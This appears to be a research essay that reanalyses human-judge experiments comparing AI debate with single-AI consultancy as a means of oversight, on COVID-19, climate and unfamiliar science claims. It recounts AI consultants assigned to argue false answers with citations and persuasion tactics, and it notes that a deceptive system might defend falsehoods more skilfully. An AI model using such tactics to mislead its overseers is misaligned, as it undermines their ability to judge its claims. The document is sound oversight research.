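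Sceptics started out about as accurate on these claims as mainstream judges. Across both protocols, mainstream judges started with the right answer in 293 of 459 sessions (64%) and sceptics in 265 of 437 (61%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore compares people with different general outlooks, and provides little evidence about people with mistaken priors.

This is less surprising given the claims. Some have no obvious connection to views about the pandemic, such as the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. On others, a sceptical outlook could help. Someone who thinks masks are useless would readily accept that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. But the same person may be too ready to believe that hydroxychloroquine works. If outlook helped sceptics on some claims and hurt them on others,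 the two effects would partly cancel in the average. Separating them would require sorting the claims by which outlook the correct answer favours, then comparing how each group responded to correct arguments that fit its outlook and correct arguments that conflicted with it.

Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 after consultancy. If judges had stated the same confidence every time, they would have overestimated their accuracy by about 15 points after debate (85% confidence, 70.1% accuracy) and 31 points after consultancy (91% confidence, 60.0% accuracy). Greater overconfidence would account for about 70% of the difference between the Brier scores, and lower accuracy for the rest. Real judges vary their confidence, so these estimates are rough.

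### When the consultant disagreed with the judge

The researchers also split the consultancies by whether the consultant argued for or against the judge's first answer. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

| The consultant argued | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the judge's answer, and was correct | 83 | 0 | 62 |
| Against the judge's answer, and was wrong | 140 | 140 | 69 |
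| For the judge's answer | 225 | 135 | 138 |
| All consultancies | 448 | 275 | 269 |

Judges switched 74.7% of the time when a correct consultant opposed them and 50.7% of the time when a wrong one did. They could therefore tell good arguments from bad to some extent, but those who started out right and faced a wrong consultant ended up no more accurate than chance.

Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement triggers resistance. If resistance means keeping one's answer, these figures don't support the idea very well. Judges gave up their first answer in 133 of the 223 sessions in which the consultant opposed it, or 60%. They kept it in the other 90 sessions, and it was correct in 69 of those.

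In the sessions with disagreement, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because judges gave way to wrong consultants 71 times and to correct ones only 62 times. If every judge had refused to change their answer, accuracy would have stayed at 62.8%.

Judges disagreed with wrong consultants more often than with right ones because they began with the right answer in 61% of consultancies, and a judge who starts out right can only disagree with a consultant who is wrong. Since the researchers assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time, about 61% of disagreements should have involved a wrong consultant, and 140 of 223 (63%) did. Any experiment with this design will produce the same imbalance if its judges know something about the questions, so an average over all disagreements mostly reflects how judges respond to bad advice.

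The same imbalance explains why consultancy didn't raise accuracy even though true arguments had an advantage. Correct consultants converted judges who disagreed with them at about 1.5 times the rate that wrong consultants did. But there were 140 chances to convert a judge away from the right answer and only 83 to convert one toward it, so correct consultants would have needed about 1.7 times the rate just to keep accuracy from falling.

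When the consultant argued for the judge's own answer, accuracy changed very little, with judges right in 135 sessions before the arguments and 138 after. The arguments may still have had an effect. Some judges may have switched in opposite directions, leaving the total almost unchanged, and others may have kept their answer and become surer of it, including some of the 90 who were wrong and heard a consultant defend their mistake.

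### Why mainstream judges did worse with a consultant

The two groups differed most when the judge was right at the start and the consultant was wrong. In these sessions, mainstream judges made a harmful switch 60.5% of the time (46 of 76), compared with 39.1% for sceptics (25 of 64). If mainstream judges had switched only as often as sceptics, they would have kept about 16 more right answers and finished at 63% accuracy instead of 56%, removing most of the gap between the groups after consultancy.

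The sceptics seem to have been harder to mislead than the mainstream judges, but no harder to correct. If they had just been more stubborn, they would also have rejected correct arguments and gained less from them. Outside the sessions where a wrong consultant opposed a right judge, the number of right answers rose by 36 among sceptics and by 29 among mainstream judges.

A possible reason is that people who accept mainstream science are used to trusting claims that come with citations, and the consultants arguing for wrong answers gave citations. Sceptics may more often ask who is behind a source. They may also have trusted the AI less or been surer of their first answers. The experiment didn't separate these traits from judges' outlooks, so it can't show which one mattered.

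The consultants' tactics don't offer much of an explanation. The researchers had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, look for various persuasion strategies in the sessions, and counted a strategy as present when both models found it. Wrong consultants used much the same mix with both kinds of judge:

| Strategy of wrong consultants | With mainstream judges | With sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
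| Citing conflicting evidence | 48% | 43% |
| Offering an alternative explanation | 35% | 30% |
| Appealing to critical thinking | 23% | 20% |

Consultants used each strategy slightly more often with mainstream judges. But these differences of 3 to 5 points are too small to explain a 21-point difference in harmful switches, and the consultants may have been reacting to what those judges wrote. Appeals to emotion, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare with all judges. Debaters relied on conflicting evidence in 67% of cases with both mainstream and sceptical judges, more often than consultants did. That is expected, since each debater has an opponent to contradict, and it may be how debate protected the mainstream judges.

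Mainstream judges who started out right were better protected in debates, where they made a harmful switch about 13% of the time. In consultancies they did so at least 32% of the time, counting only the 46 switches towards a wrong consultant, even though about half of their consultants were defending the truth.

### Whether outlook made a difference

To test whether debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, the researchers compared how much each group's accuracy differed between consultancy and debate, using odds ratios. After consultancy, mainstream judges were right 127 times and wrong 100 times, so their odds of being right were 1.27 to 1. Sceptics were right 142 times and wrong 79 times, for odds of 1.80 to 1. Dividing the mainstream judges' odds by the sceptics' gives an odds ratio of 0.71, and a value below 1 means that mainstream judges did worse.

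The researchers' own estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for the same person making several judgments and adjusts for other characteristics, such as experience with AI.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream against sceptical, after consultancy | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Mainstream against sceptical, after debate | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.71 | 0.66 |
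| Change between the two protocols (the interaction) | 1.55 | 0.87 to 2.74 | 0.13 |

The key result is the interaction, which is roughly the second ratio divided by the first and would be 1 if outlook made no difference to the benefit of debate over consultancy. The estimate of 1.55 means that switching from consultancy to debate multiplied mainstream judges' odds of being right by a factor about one and a half times as large as the factor for sceptics. But the confidence interval includes 1, and if outlook made no difference, about 13% of experiments of this size would give an interaction at least this far from 1. Rahman and colleagues conclude cautiously that debate "may equalize performance across belief groups".

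The sceptics' own 4.7-point gap between debate and consultancy is weaker evidence still, with a p-value of 0.2. The gap was significant for mainstream judges and not for sceptics, but this doesn't show that the two groups differ, because results on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold can be quite close together. This is why researchers test the interaction directly.

The researchers adjusted for political stance when they analysed consultancy, and for whether people lived in a city, suburb or rural area when they analysed debate. They chose the second variable partly by an automatic procedure that keeps the variables that fit best, which can make results look firmer than they are. It hardly matters here, because the raw counts give ratios of 0.71, 1.11 and 1.57, almost the same as the adjusted ones.

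The small number of judges is a more serious limitation. Although there were 896 sessions, outlook varied only between judges, and no outlook had more than 34 judges. Several judgments by one person are less informative than the same number by different people, because someone who is easily misled is likely to be misled repeatedly. Even a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person would make 448 debates judged by 51 people only as informative as about 250 independent ones.

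The difference in harmful switches, 60.5% against 39.1%, looks more convincing than the interaction. If all the sessions were independent, chance would produce a difference that large in only about one in 90 experiments. They were not independent, although each judge contributed only about two sessions to this comparison on average. The data also allow many other comparisons, and the most striking of them will often look unlikely to be chance even when it is. The most promising finding about the effects of outlook in this experiment is that mainstream judges may be easier to mislead, and a new experiment could test this with a prediction made in advance.

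### Practice and selection among the debate judges

Debate's overall advantage over consultancy, 70.1% against 60.0%, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the researchers did not assign judges to the two protocols at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore be due to differences in the judges rather than the protocol.

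The selected judges don't seem to have known more about COVID-19. They started with the right answer in 63.2% of debates, and the full group did so in 61.4% of consultancies. But the selected judges may have been better at weighing arguments. As a rough calculation, if the 17 judges who left had done an average share of the consultancies, about 112 sessions, and had guessed, they would have got 56 right. The other 51 judges would then have been right in 213 of their 336 consultancies, or 63%, and the advantage of debate would shrink from 10 points to about 7. Selection would explain the whole advantage only if the judges who left had been right just 30% of the time, much less often than by guessing.

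Practice is harder to rule out. By the time judges saw their first debate, they had done six or seven consultancies on average, and in about half of them the AI had argued for something false. Some judges may have learned to be more suspicious. If so, mainstream judges probably had more to learn, since the consultancies suggest they were more trusting at first. Practice could then have made the two groups perform similarly in the debates, even if debate itself had no such effect. Comparing judges' earliest consultancies with their last ones would give some idea of how much they learned, and a new experiment could avoid the problem by having half the judges start with debates.

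### Climate claims

The final version of the paper adds human judgments of claims about climate change, which an earlier version had tested only with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably about 4. An advantage that small would be much less certain, because the margin of error on the difference between protocols is about 6 points either way in an experiment the size of the COVID-19 one.

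Other research also suggests that people who are sceptical about climate change can be persuaded. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, some people discussed their reservations about climate change with a language model, while others read a message about the scientific consensus. The conversations made people less convinced of their reservations, but the consensus message had no significant effect. People's prior beliefs did not change how well the conversations worked. Republicans' confidence in their reservations fell substantially, though by less than that of Democrats and Independents. A month later, 35% to 40% of the effect remained.

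In that experiment, the model tried to bring people closer to the scientific view, much like a consultant who always argues for the correct answer. The sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment also responded to correct arguments. Their apparent advantage over mainstream judges came from resisting incorrect ones, and an experiment can't measure this resistance if the AI argues only for the accepted science.

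## Judges with a mistaken background belief about unfamiliar science

In the COVID-19 experiment, sceptics started out about as accurate as mainstream judges, so comparing the two groups revealed little about people whose beliefs lead them to wrong answers. Carro and colleagues tested such people more directly, using scientific developments that few non-specialists follow. They recorded whether each participant had a basic fact about the topic right, and asked a more specific question before and after AI systems argued about it. Debate raised accuracy on the specific questions, while consultancy barely changed it. People who had the basic fact wrong gained most from debate, but they also had far more wrong answers to correct.

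### Ten topics and a hundred questions

The topics are supersonic aircraft, 3D printing of human organs, controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, embryo models grown without sperm or egg, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets outside the solar system. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, for example that scientists have or have not captured an image of a black hole. They then wrote 100 pairs of specific statements, ten per topic. The true statement in each pair came from a reliable source such as NASA. The false one had to be consistent with the false general statement and match the true one in length and detail, so that non-experts would find both plausible.

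The researchers deliberately sought judges with weak priors. Rahman and colleagues had used topics on which many people hold strong views, and earlier research suggests that confirmation bias depends on how familiar a topic is. Unfamiliar topics also produce a mix of right and wrong first answers, so researchers can count both helpful and harmful switches. However, the results may not apply to firm beliefs, since judges' confidence in their specific answers before the debates averaged only 58 out of 100.

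On all ten topics, scientists have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false general belief is that they haven't or can't. Judges with the false belief may therefore be people who generally doubt announcements of scientific progress. More seriously, anything that made judges more willing to believe in technological achievements would have raised their accuracy on these questions, even if they hadn't weighed the arguments. The side defending the truth could also name real aircraft and supercomputers, while its opponent had to deny that they existed or worked. Debate might do worse on topics where the impressive claim is false.

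### How a false general belief leads to a wrong answer

One question on supersonic aircraft concerns US policy in the 1970s. The statement marked true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which significantly constrained the existing market. The statement marked false is that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights but later gave up, concluding that they weren't viable. A judge who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft has an obvious reason to choose the research statement, since a government would be unlikely to ban flights that no aircraft could make.

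Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that such aircraft have never existed. If they haven't, the judge gives the ban a 5% chance of being the right answer, and if they have, a 60% chance. The judge's overall probability for the ban is then

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.27.

If a debate convinces the judge that supersonic aircraft almost certainly exist, at 95%, the calculation becomes

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

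The judge now switches to the right answer without having learned anything about American policy. But correcting the background belief raises the judge's confidence in that answer to only slightly above 50%, and raising it further would require evidence about the ban itself.

The participants' general and specific beliefs were only loosely connected. Across the human experiments, 67% of people gave the specific answer that fitted their general belief, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result would be the same if about a third had reasoned from their general belief and the rest had guessed. The connection was stronger among the 45 debate judges with a false general belief, 36 of whom (80%) began with the false specific answer.

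In the opening round of this debate, one debater argued that the 1973 American ban had kept Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976, off profitable routes. The other replied that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," arguing that American research had shown supersonic airliners were not viable.

The answer marked false is closer to real history than this exchange suggests. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* (2026), the government began a programme to develop a supersonic airliner in 1963, cancelled it in 1971 because of high costs and slow development, and banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* (2018) dates Concorde's first passenger flight to January 1976, so Concorde had no passenger service for the ban to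 restrict in 1973, although the ban later helped confine it to a few ocean routes. A judge who knew this history well might reasonably choose the answer marked false.

The debater defending that statement could have made a strong argument from these dates, but the rules required each debater to reason from its own general statement and never assume the opposing one. This debater therefore had to argue as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed.

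Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts checked the statements. At least one of the general beliefs is also doubtful. On the bioprinting topic, the researchers classed participants as mistaken if they thought nobody had yet 3D-printed human organs. But ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, says that printing a working, human-sized organ "has to date been impossible". Unless "organ" covers much simpler pieces of tissue, some people classed as mistaken were better informed than those classed as correct. The researchers spread participants evenly over the topics, so this problem affects about a tenth of participants.

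### One session per person

The three experiments with individual judges included 261 people recruited through Prolific. Of these, 92 judged a debate, 80 judged a consultancy, and 89 read a debate and then answered a question on a different subtopic. In two further experiments, judges deliberated in groups. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment might have learned from earlier sessions, but nobody could do so here because each person took part in only one.

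Participants chose between the two general statements, then between the two specific ones, and rated their confidence in the specific answer from 0 to 100. After three rounds of argument, they took an attention check, then gave a second answer and confidence rating. The researchers excluded people who failed the check or finished too quickly, and sometimes removed others at random to balance the two belief groups. Of about 690 people recruited across the five experiments, 507 remained, so the results come from fairly attentive readers.

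Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant, without knowing what the judge believed. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, up to 100 words each. A consultant had the same limit, and the judge could ask it questions. Michael's team had kept the total length equal, but here debate judges read up to 600 words of argument and consultancy judges only about 300, so some of debate's advantage may come from the extra material.

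The side defending the false answer may have been at a disadvantage in both protocols. The researchers made advocates reason from an assigned general statement partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that, on subjective questions, models are less persuasive when they argue against their own prior position. Opus 4.5 very probably learned about Concorde in training, and may have argued poorly that Concorde didn't exist. A system trying to deceive its supervisor might defend a falsehood more skilfully.

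### Accuracy before and after

The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Protocol and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 29 (61.7%) | 33 (70.2%) |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 (20.0%) | 20 (44.4%) |
| Debate, all | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 29 (60.4%) | 28 (58.3%) |
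| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 12 (37.5%) | 11 (34.4%) |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance. Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. The researchers report a higher p-value, .028, because they corrected for the number of tests they ran.

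After the debates, the judges gave only 53 right answers out of 92 (58%), when random guessing would give 46 on average. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 46, in either direction, about one time in six. So there is good evidence that debate improved these judges' answers, but only weak evidence that it made them better than guessing. Khan's human judges reached 88%, but their debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations.

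Guessing could explain some of the gain. Four of the 38 judges who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong answer. If judges who started out wrong switched at random at the same rate, this would account for about six of the 19 corrections. Subtracting the four switches to the wrong answer leaves a net gain of about two right answers from guessing, compared with the actual net gain of 15. The arguments most likely explain the rest, but this is an estimate because there was no control group.

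Consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while their number of right answers fell from 41 to 39.

The size of debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of it for human judges, and they describe random assignment to subtopics but not to protocols. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed by more, 19 points with a margin of about 17, but that difference depends partly on the debate group's lower starting accuracy. The individual switches show the contrast between the protocols more clearly.

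### Switches per opportunity

The researchers report switches as a percentage of all judges in a group. Among debate judges, 28.9% of those with the false general belief made a helpful switch, compared with 12.8% of those with the true one. But the first group had twice as many wrong answers to correct, so the next table gives the rates per opportunity.

| Protocol and general belief | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
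|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 2 of 29 (7%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Debate, false belief | 2 of 9 (22%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Debate, all | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy, true belief | 11 of 29 (38%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Consultancy, false belief | 7 of 12 (58%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Consultancy, all | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In debate, the two groups corrected their wrong answers at almost the same rate. Accuracy rose by 24 points among judges with the false belief and by 9 points among the others, mainly because the groups started at different accuracies. If both groups had shared the overall debate rates of 11% and 35%, their starting accuracies alone would have produced gains of 26 and 7 points.

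In these debates, judges with a false background belief were apparently no harder to correct than judges with the true belief, but the numbers are far too small to rule out such an effect. The 3-point difference between the groups' correction rates has a margin of error of about 27 points. If one more judge with the true belief had corrected a wrong answer, that group's rate would have been 39%, higher than the other group's. Each belief group exceeded the planned minimum of 20 people, but the switch rates count only judges who had the opportunity to make each switch, which divides the belief groups further, into groups as small as nine.

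The debates also addressed the false belief directly. Each debater had to reason from its general statement, so a judge who thought that supersonic aircraft didn't exist heard one debater describe Concorde. The experiment therefore doesn't test Irving and colleagues' concern about premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Even with the false belief openly in dispute, about two-thirds of the wrong answers remained in both groups.

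In consultancy, background beliefs may have mattered more. Judges with the false belief gave up 7 of their 12 right answers and corrected 6 of 20 wrong ones, while the other judges gave up 11 of 29 and corrected 10 of 19. Both differences would be expected if people more readily accept arguments that fit their existing beliefs. A consultant defending a false specific statement had to argue from the false general one, which these judges already believed, and no opponent contradicted it. But chance could easily produce either difference. If two fewer of those 12 judges had given up their right answer, the rate would have been 42%, close to the other group's 38%.

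Judges corrected about as many of their wrong answers after debate (35%) as after consultancy (41%), but they gave up only 11% of their right answers after debate, compared with 44% after consultancy. If the two protocols were equally likely to make judges give up right answers, a gap that large would arise about once in 1,000 experiments. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this is the most striking of several comparisons the table allows. Still, the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment showed the same pattern.

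Debate helped here mainly by keeping a misleading adviser from talking judges out of right answers. If the consultancy judges had given up right answers only as often as the debate judges did, about 53 of the 80 would have finished with the right answer instead of 39.

Consultancy judges may have adopted whatever answer the consultant argued for. They switched in each direction at similar rates, and a judge who always adopts the consultant's answer will be right half the time. The consultant would be expected to oppose the judge's first answer in about 40 of the 80 sessions, and there were 34 switches. If only judges who met opposition switched, about 85% of them did so, compared with 60% in the COVID-19 experiment. This is an estimate, because the researchers do not break down the human results by which statement the consultant defended, and the true figure is probably lower, because some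 judges may have guessed both times. But judges with weak priors on an unfamiliar subject had little reason to resist a fluent consultant.

### A question the debate had not covered

A debate that corrects a judge's background belief should also help the judge answer other questions that depend on that belief. To test this, the researchers had 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about another subtopic of the same topic. For example, someone who had read the debate about US policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight, which disrupted the market, or a test flight, which showed that supersonic aircraft weren't feasible. It was a commercial flight, an Air France Concorde bound for New York that crashed after taking off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground, according to the Congressional Research Service.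 A judge who had learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers could have worked out the answer.

Before the debate, 50.6% of these people answered their first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new one correctly. The 58.4% figure was not statistically distinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Because the two questions were different, someone could also go from wrong to right by getting an easier question the second time. A better baseline is the 48.5% of specific questions that participants across all the human experiments answered correctly before any debate or consultancy. This comparison suggests a benefit of about 10 points if the new questions were of average difficulty.

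Judges' final accuracy was almost the same whether they answered the original question (57.6%) or a new one (58.4%). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate's benefit therefore carried over in full. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the new question to 13 points in favour of the original, which is wide enough to include both full carry-over and none.

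The results fit the idea that debates corrected the background belief. Among people who started with the false belief, right answers rose from 15 to 23 out of 48. Among those who did not hold it, they went from 30 to 29 out of 41. However, the researchers asked about the general belief only at the start, so they could not check whether it had changed. The experiment could easily be extended to ask again after the debate. The carry-over may also depend on the rule that made advocates argue about the general belief. In an ordinary debate, a judge could be persuaded on the narrow question but keep the mistaken belief behind the original answer, and then make the same kind of error on the next question.

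## Whether confident judges resist correction

In debates about COVID-19, judges who were confident in a wrong answer corrected it about half as often as judges who were unsure. Confident judges were also no better at holding on to right answers. When judges heard a single consultant instead, confidence seemed to give them some protection against being misled. But nobody assigned judges their confidence, so these differences may partly reflect which people were confident and which claims they were confident about.

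### Switches by starting confidence

Rahman and colleagues sorted sessions by the confidence rating that judges gave with their first answer. Ratings up to 40 out of 100 counted as low, 40 to 70 as moderate, and 70 to 100 as strong. For each band, the researchers published the final accuracy and the rates of helpful and harmful switches. Together with the formula that connects these rates to accuracy, this is enough to recover how accurate each group was at the start. For strongly confident judges in debate, for example,

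0.707 = *a* × (1 − 0.131) + (1 − *a*) × 0.333,

which gives a starting accuracy *a* of 70%. The starting accuracies and counts in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Protocol and starting confidence | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, low | 60 | 56.7% | 76.7% | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |
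| Debate, moderate | 159 | 56.0% | 66.7% | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 35 of 70 (50.0%) |
| Debate, strong | 229 | 69.9% | 70.7% | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| Consultancy, low | 55 | 49.1% | 56.4% | 11 of 27 (40.7%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Consultancy, moderate | 158 | 55.1% | 56.3% | 31 of 87 (35.6%) | 33 of 71 (46.5%) |
| Consultancy, strong | 235 | 68.5% | 63.4% | 43 of 161 (26.7%) | 31 of 74 (41.9%) |

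Judges gave 31 more right answers after the debates than before them. Strongly confident judges took part in just over half the debates but accounted for only two of those extra right answers, so they would have been almost as accurate if they had ignored the arguments. The share of wrong initial answers that judges corrected fell steadily as confidence rose, from 61.5% to 33.3%. If the sessions were independent, chance would produce a trend that strong less than once in 100 experiments, but each judge contributed several sessions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

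In consultancy, confident judges gave up 26.7% of their right answers, compared with 40.7% for unsure judges. Chance would produce a trend like this in about one in 15 experiments, so it is less certain that confidence protects right answers in consultancy than that it affects correction in debate. About half the consultants argued for the right answer, so even confident judges probably gave up a right answer more than 40% of the time when their consultant argued against it.

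Even so, confident judges were the only group that consultancy made less accurate. They ended with 12 fewer right answers, while the other judges ended with six more. Confident judges started with 161 right answers and 74 wrong ones, an accuracy of 68.5%. At the rates they switched in each direction, a group's accuracy would stay the same if it started at 61% and fall if it started higher.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy at every confidence level, by 20 points at low confidence, 10 at moderate and 7 at strong. The 7-point advantage is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues describe it as approaching significance but report a p-value below 0.01, while the p-value calculated from the counts is about 0.09. The advantage also came entirely from confident judges who started with the right answer and kept it more often after debate. Those who started with the wrong answer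 corrected it less often after debate (33.3%) than after consultancy (41.9%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, one reason might be that a debate always includes someone defending the judge's mistake, whereas nobody else defends it when a consultant argues for the right answer.

Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges' confidence moved towards the truth, which can happen without a judge switching answers. It did so in about 59% of debates and 49% of consultancies, but they did not break these results down by starting confidence. Some of the 46 confident judges who kept a wrong answer after a debate may therefore have become less sure of it.

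### A smaller difference on unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their experiments on unfamiliar science. They split judges into less and more confident groups at three cut-offs (the median rating, 50 and 70). Debate raised accuracy by 3.8 to 4.6 points more in the less confident group, but none of these differences was statistically significant (all p > .15).

For comparison, dividing the COVID-19 debates at a rating of 70 gives a difference of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 9. The difference among Carro's judges is smaller, but the sample was only about 220 people, so the margin of error is at least 12 points. This result is compatible with no effect of confidence or with an effect as large as the one in the COVID-19 debates.

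The effect itself could also be smaller on unfamiliar topics. Carro's judges mostly had weak priors, and someone who rates a guess about bioprinting at 75 may give it up more easily than someone who has held a view on masks for years. A rating out of 100 does not distinguish a confident guess from a belief defended in arguments.

### Other reasons why confident judges gained less

In the COVID-19 debates, accuracy rose by 20 points among unsure judges and by 1 point among confident judges. Part of this gap arose because more of the confident judges were already right, which left fewer who could improve. If confident judges had switched answers at the same rates as unsure judges, their accuracy would have risen by about 10 points. Starting accuracy therefore explains roughly half of the 19-point gap, and the rest comes from differences in how often the two groups switched.

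Guessing could also have raised the correction rate of unsure judges. In the debates, however, they gave up only 4 of their 34 right answers, far fewer than if they had been guessing. In consultancy, they switched 41% and 54% of the time, close to the rates expected if they had guessed or adopted whatever the consultant said.

People also differ in how they use a confidence scale. One judge may rate nearly every answer at 90, while another rarely goes above 60. If judges who give higher ratings are also less willing to reconsider, the differences between confidence bands partly reflect differences between people, and lowering a particular judge's confidence might not make that judge more willing to reconsider. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment completed almost nine debates each on average, so researchers could check this by comparing each judge's confident answers with their unsure ones.

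The claims themselves are harder to rule out as an explanation. *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) describes the psychologist Asher Koriat's argument that confidence depends on cues such as how familiar an answer feels and how easily it comes to mind. If so, people will hold a popular wrong answer as confidently as a popular right one. Confident mistakes would then cluster on claims where the wrong answer seems especially natural, and even an unsure judge might be hard to correct on those claims.

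Separating the effect of confidence from the effect of the claim requires comparing confident and unsure judges who started with the same wrong answer to the same claim. Rahman's team used a pool of 121 claims, and judges started with a wrong answer in 165 debates, which leaves only one or two such debates per claim, too few for this comparison. A new experiment could have 100 people judge each of 10 claims.

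### Experiments that changed people's confidence

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by changing people's confidence directly. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) did this with a simple visual task in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 28 people decided whether a set of dots was moving left or right and said how sure they were. They then saw more dots moving in the same direction and answered again, so the new evidence always favoured the right answer. The researchers adjusted the first set of dots, which made people slightly more confident but no more accurate.

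People whose confidence rose more changed their minds less often, with a correlation of −0.69, and this pattern appeared in all three of the team's experiments. Differences in accuracy or speed did not explain it, but a correlation between people is less conclusive than a drop in changes of mind across the whole group would be. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people's initial confidence also predicted whether they changed their minds, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and the strength of the visual evidence.

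Rollwage and colleagues then asked how confidence has this effect. They used a model in which the brain collects evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers. A confident person might start closer to the threshold for their first answer, which corresponds to higher prior odds. This can be reasonable, because people are often confident when they have already seen good evidence. Alternatively, the person might show confirmation bias by taking in contrary evidence more slowly, which corresponds to shrinking the likelihood ratio of arguments for the other side.

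The model fitted best when confidence had both effects, with the larger effect being on how people took in evidence. In another experiment, the researchers recorded magnetic brain activity in 25 people. After confident decisions, a signal that normally tracked new evidence hardly responded to evidence that contradicted the first answer.

Not all research on simple judgments finds that people neglect contrary evidence. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people judged the average colour of eight shapes. When judging their confidence, people gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their choice. However, they were using the same evidence they had used to choose, whereas Rollwage's participants received new evidence after committing to an answer, as a debate judge does after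 recording a first answer.

Research on memory suggests that confident mistakes can be easier to correct than tentative ones. Metcalfe and Eich asked 29 students 64 general-knowledge questions and recorded how sure they were of each answer. A computer then showed them a different answer, which was true if the student had been wrong and plausible but false if the student had been right. Students were not told whether it was true. Those who had been wrong later remembered the computer's answer better if they had been confident in their mistake. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect, and one common explanation is that people pay more attention when they are surprised.

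Students could remember an answer without still believing it. At the end, they had to give the answer they thought was factually correct. Their confidence in an original mistake made no clear difference to whether they corrected it (the correlation was 0.08), but those more confident in an original right answer were much more likely to return to it (0.52). This pattern differs from the one in the COVID-19 debates, but the students had little reason to defend a wrong answer to a trivia question, and nobody gave them arguments for keeping it.

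### What an ideal judge would do

Under the odds rule, confident judges should correct fewer of their mistakes than unsure ones if their confidence is justified. In the COVID-19 experiment, confidence predicted initial accuracy only modestly. Across both protocols, strongly confident judges started with the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 56% for moderately confident judges and 53% for unsure ones.

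A judge whose first answers are right 69% of the time should give a first answer odds of about 2.2 to 1. Arguments worth 3 to 1 against that answer should then change the verdict. But if the judge rates the answer at 85 and really considers it 85% likely to be right, the judge's odds are nearly 6 to 1, and the same arguments will not change the verdict even if the judge weighs them perfectly.

Judges also appear to have started out overconfident. Before hearing any arguments, they had Brier scores of 0.272 in the debate sessions and 0.266 in the consultancies, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

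Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, argue from simulations that discounting contrary evidence can help people who have a good sense of whether they are right. Such people discount contrary evidence mainly when their answer is correct, and look for new information when they realise they are wrong. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment had only a weak sense of whether they were right, so they had less to gain from trusting their confidence.

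It is harder to tell whether confident judges in the debates lost accuracy by resisting correction too much. Unsure judges reached 77% accuracy, so the debates seem to have contained useful information. If confident judges had decided the same debates as unsure judges would have, they might also have reached about 77%, instead of 71%. But the 77% comes from only 60 sessions and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Judges with low and moderate confidence together reached 69%, no better than the confident judges' first answers.

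### Keeping only the surest verdicts

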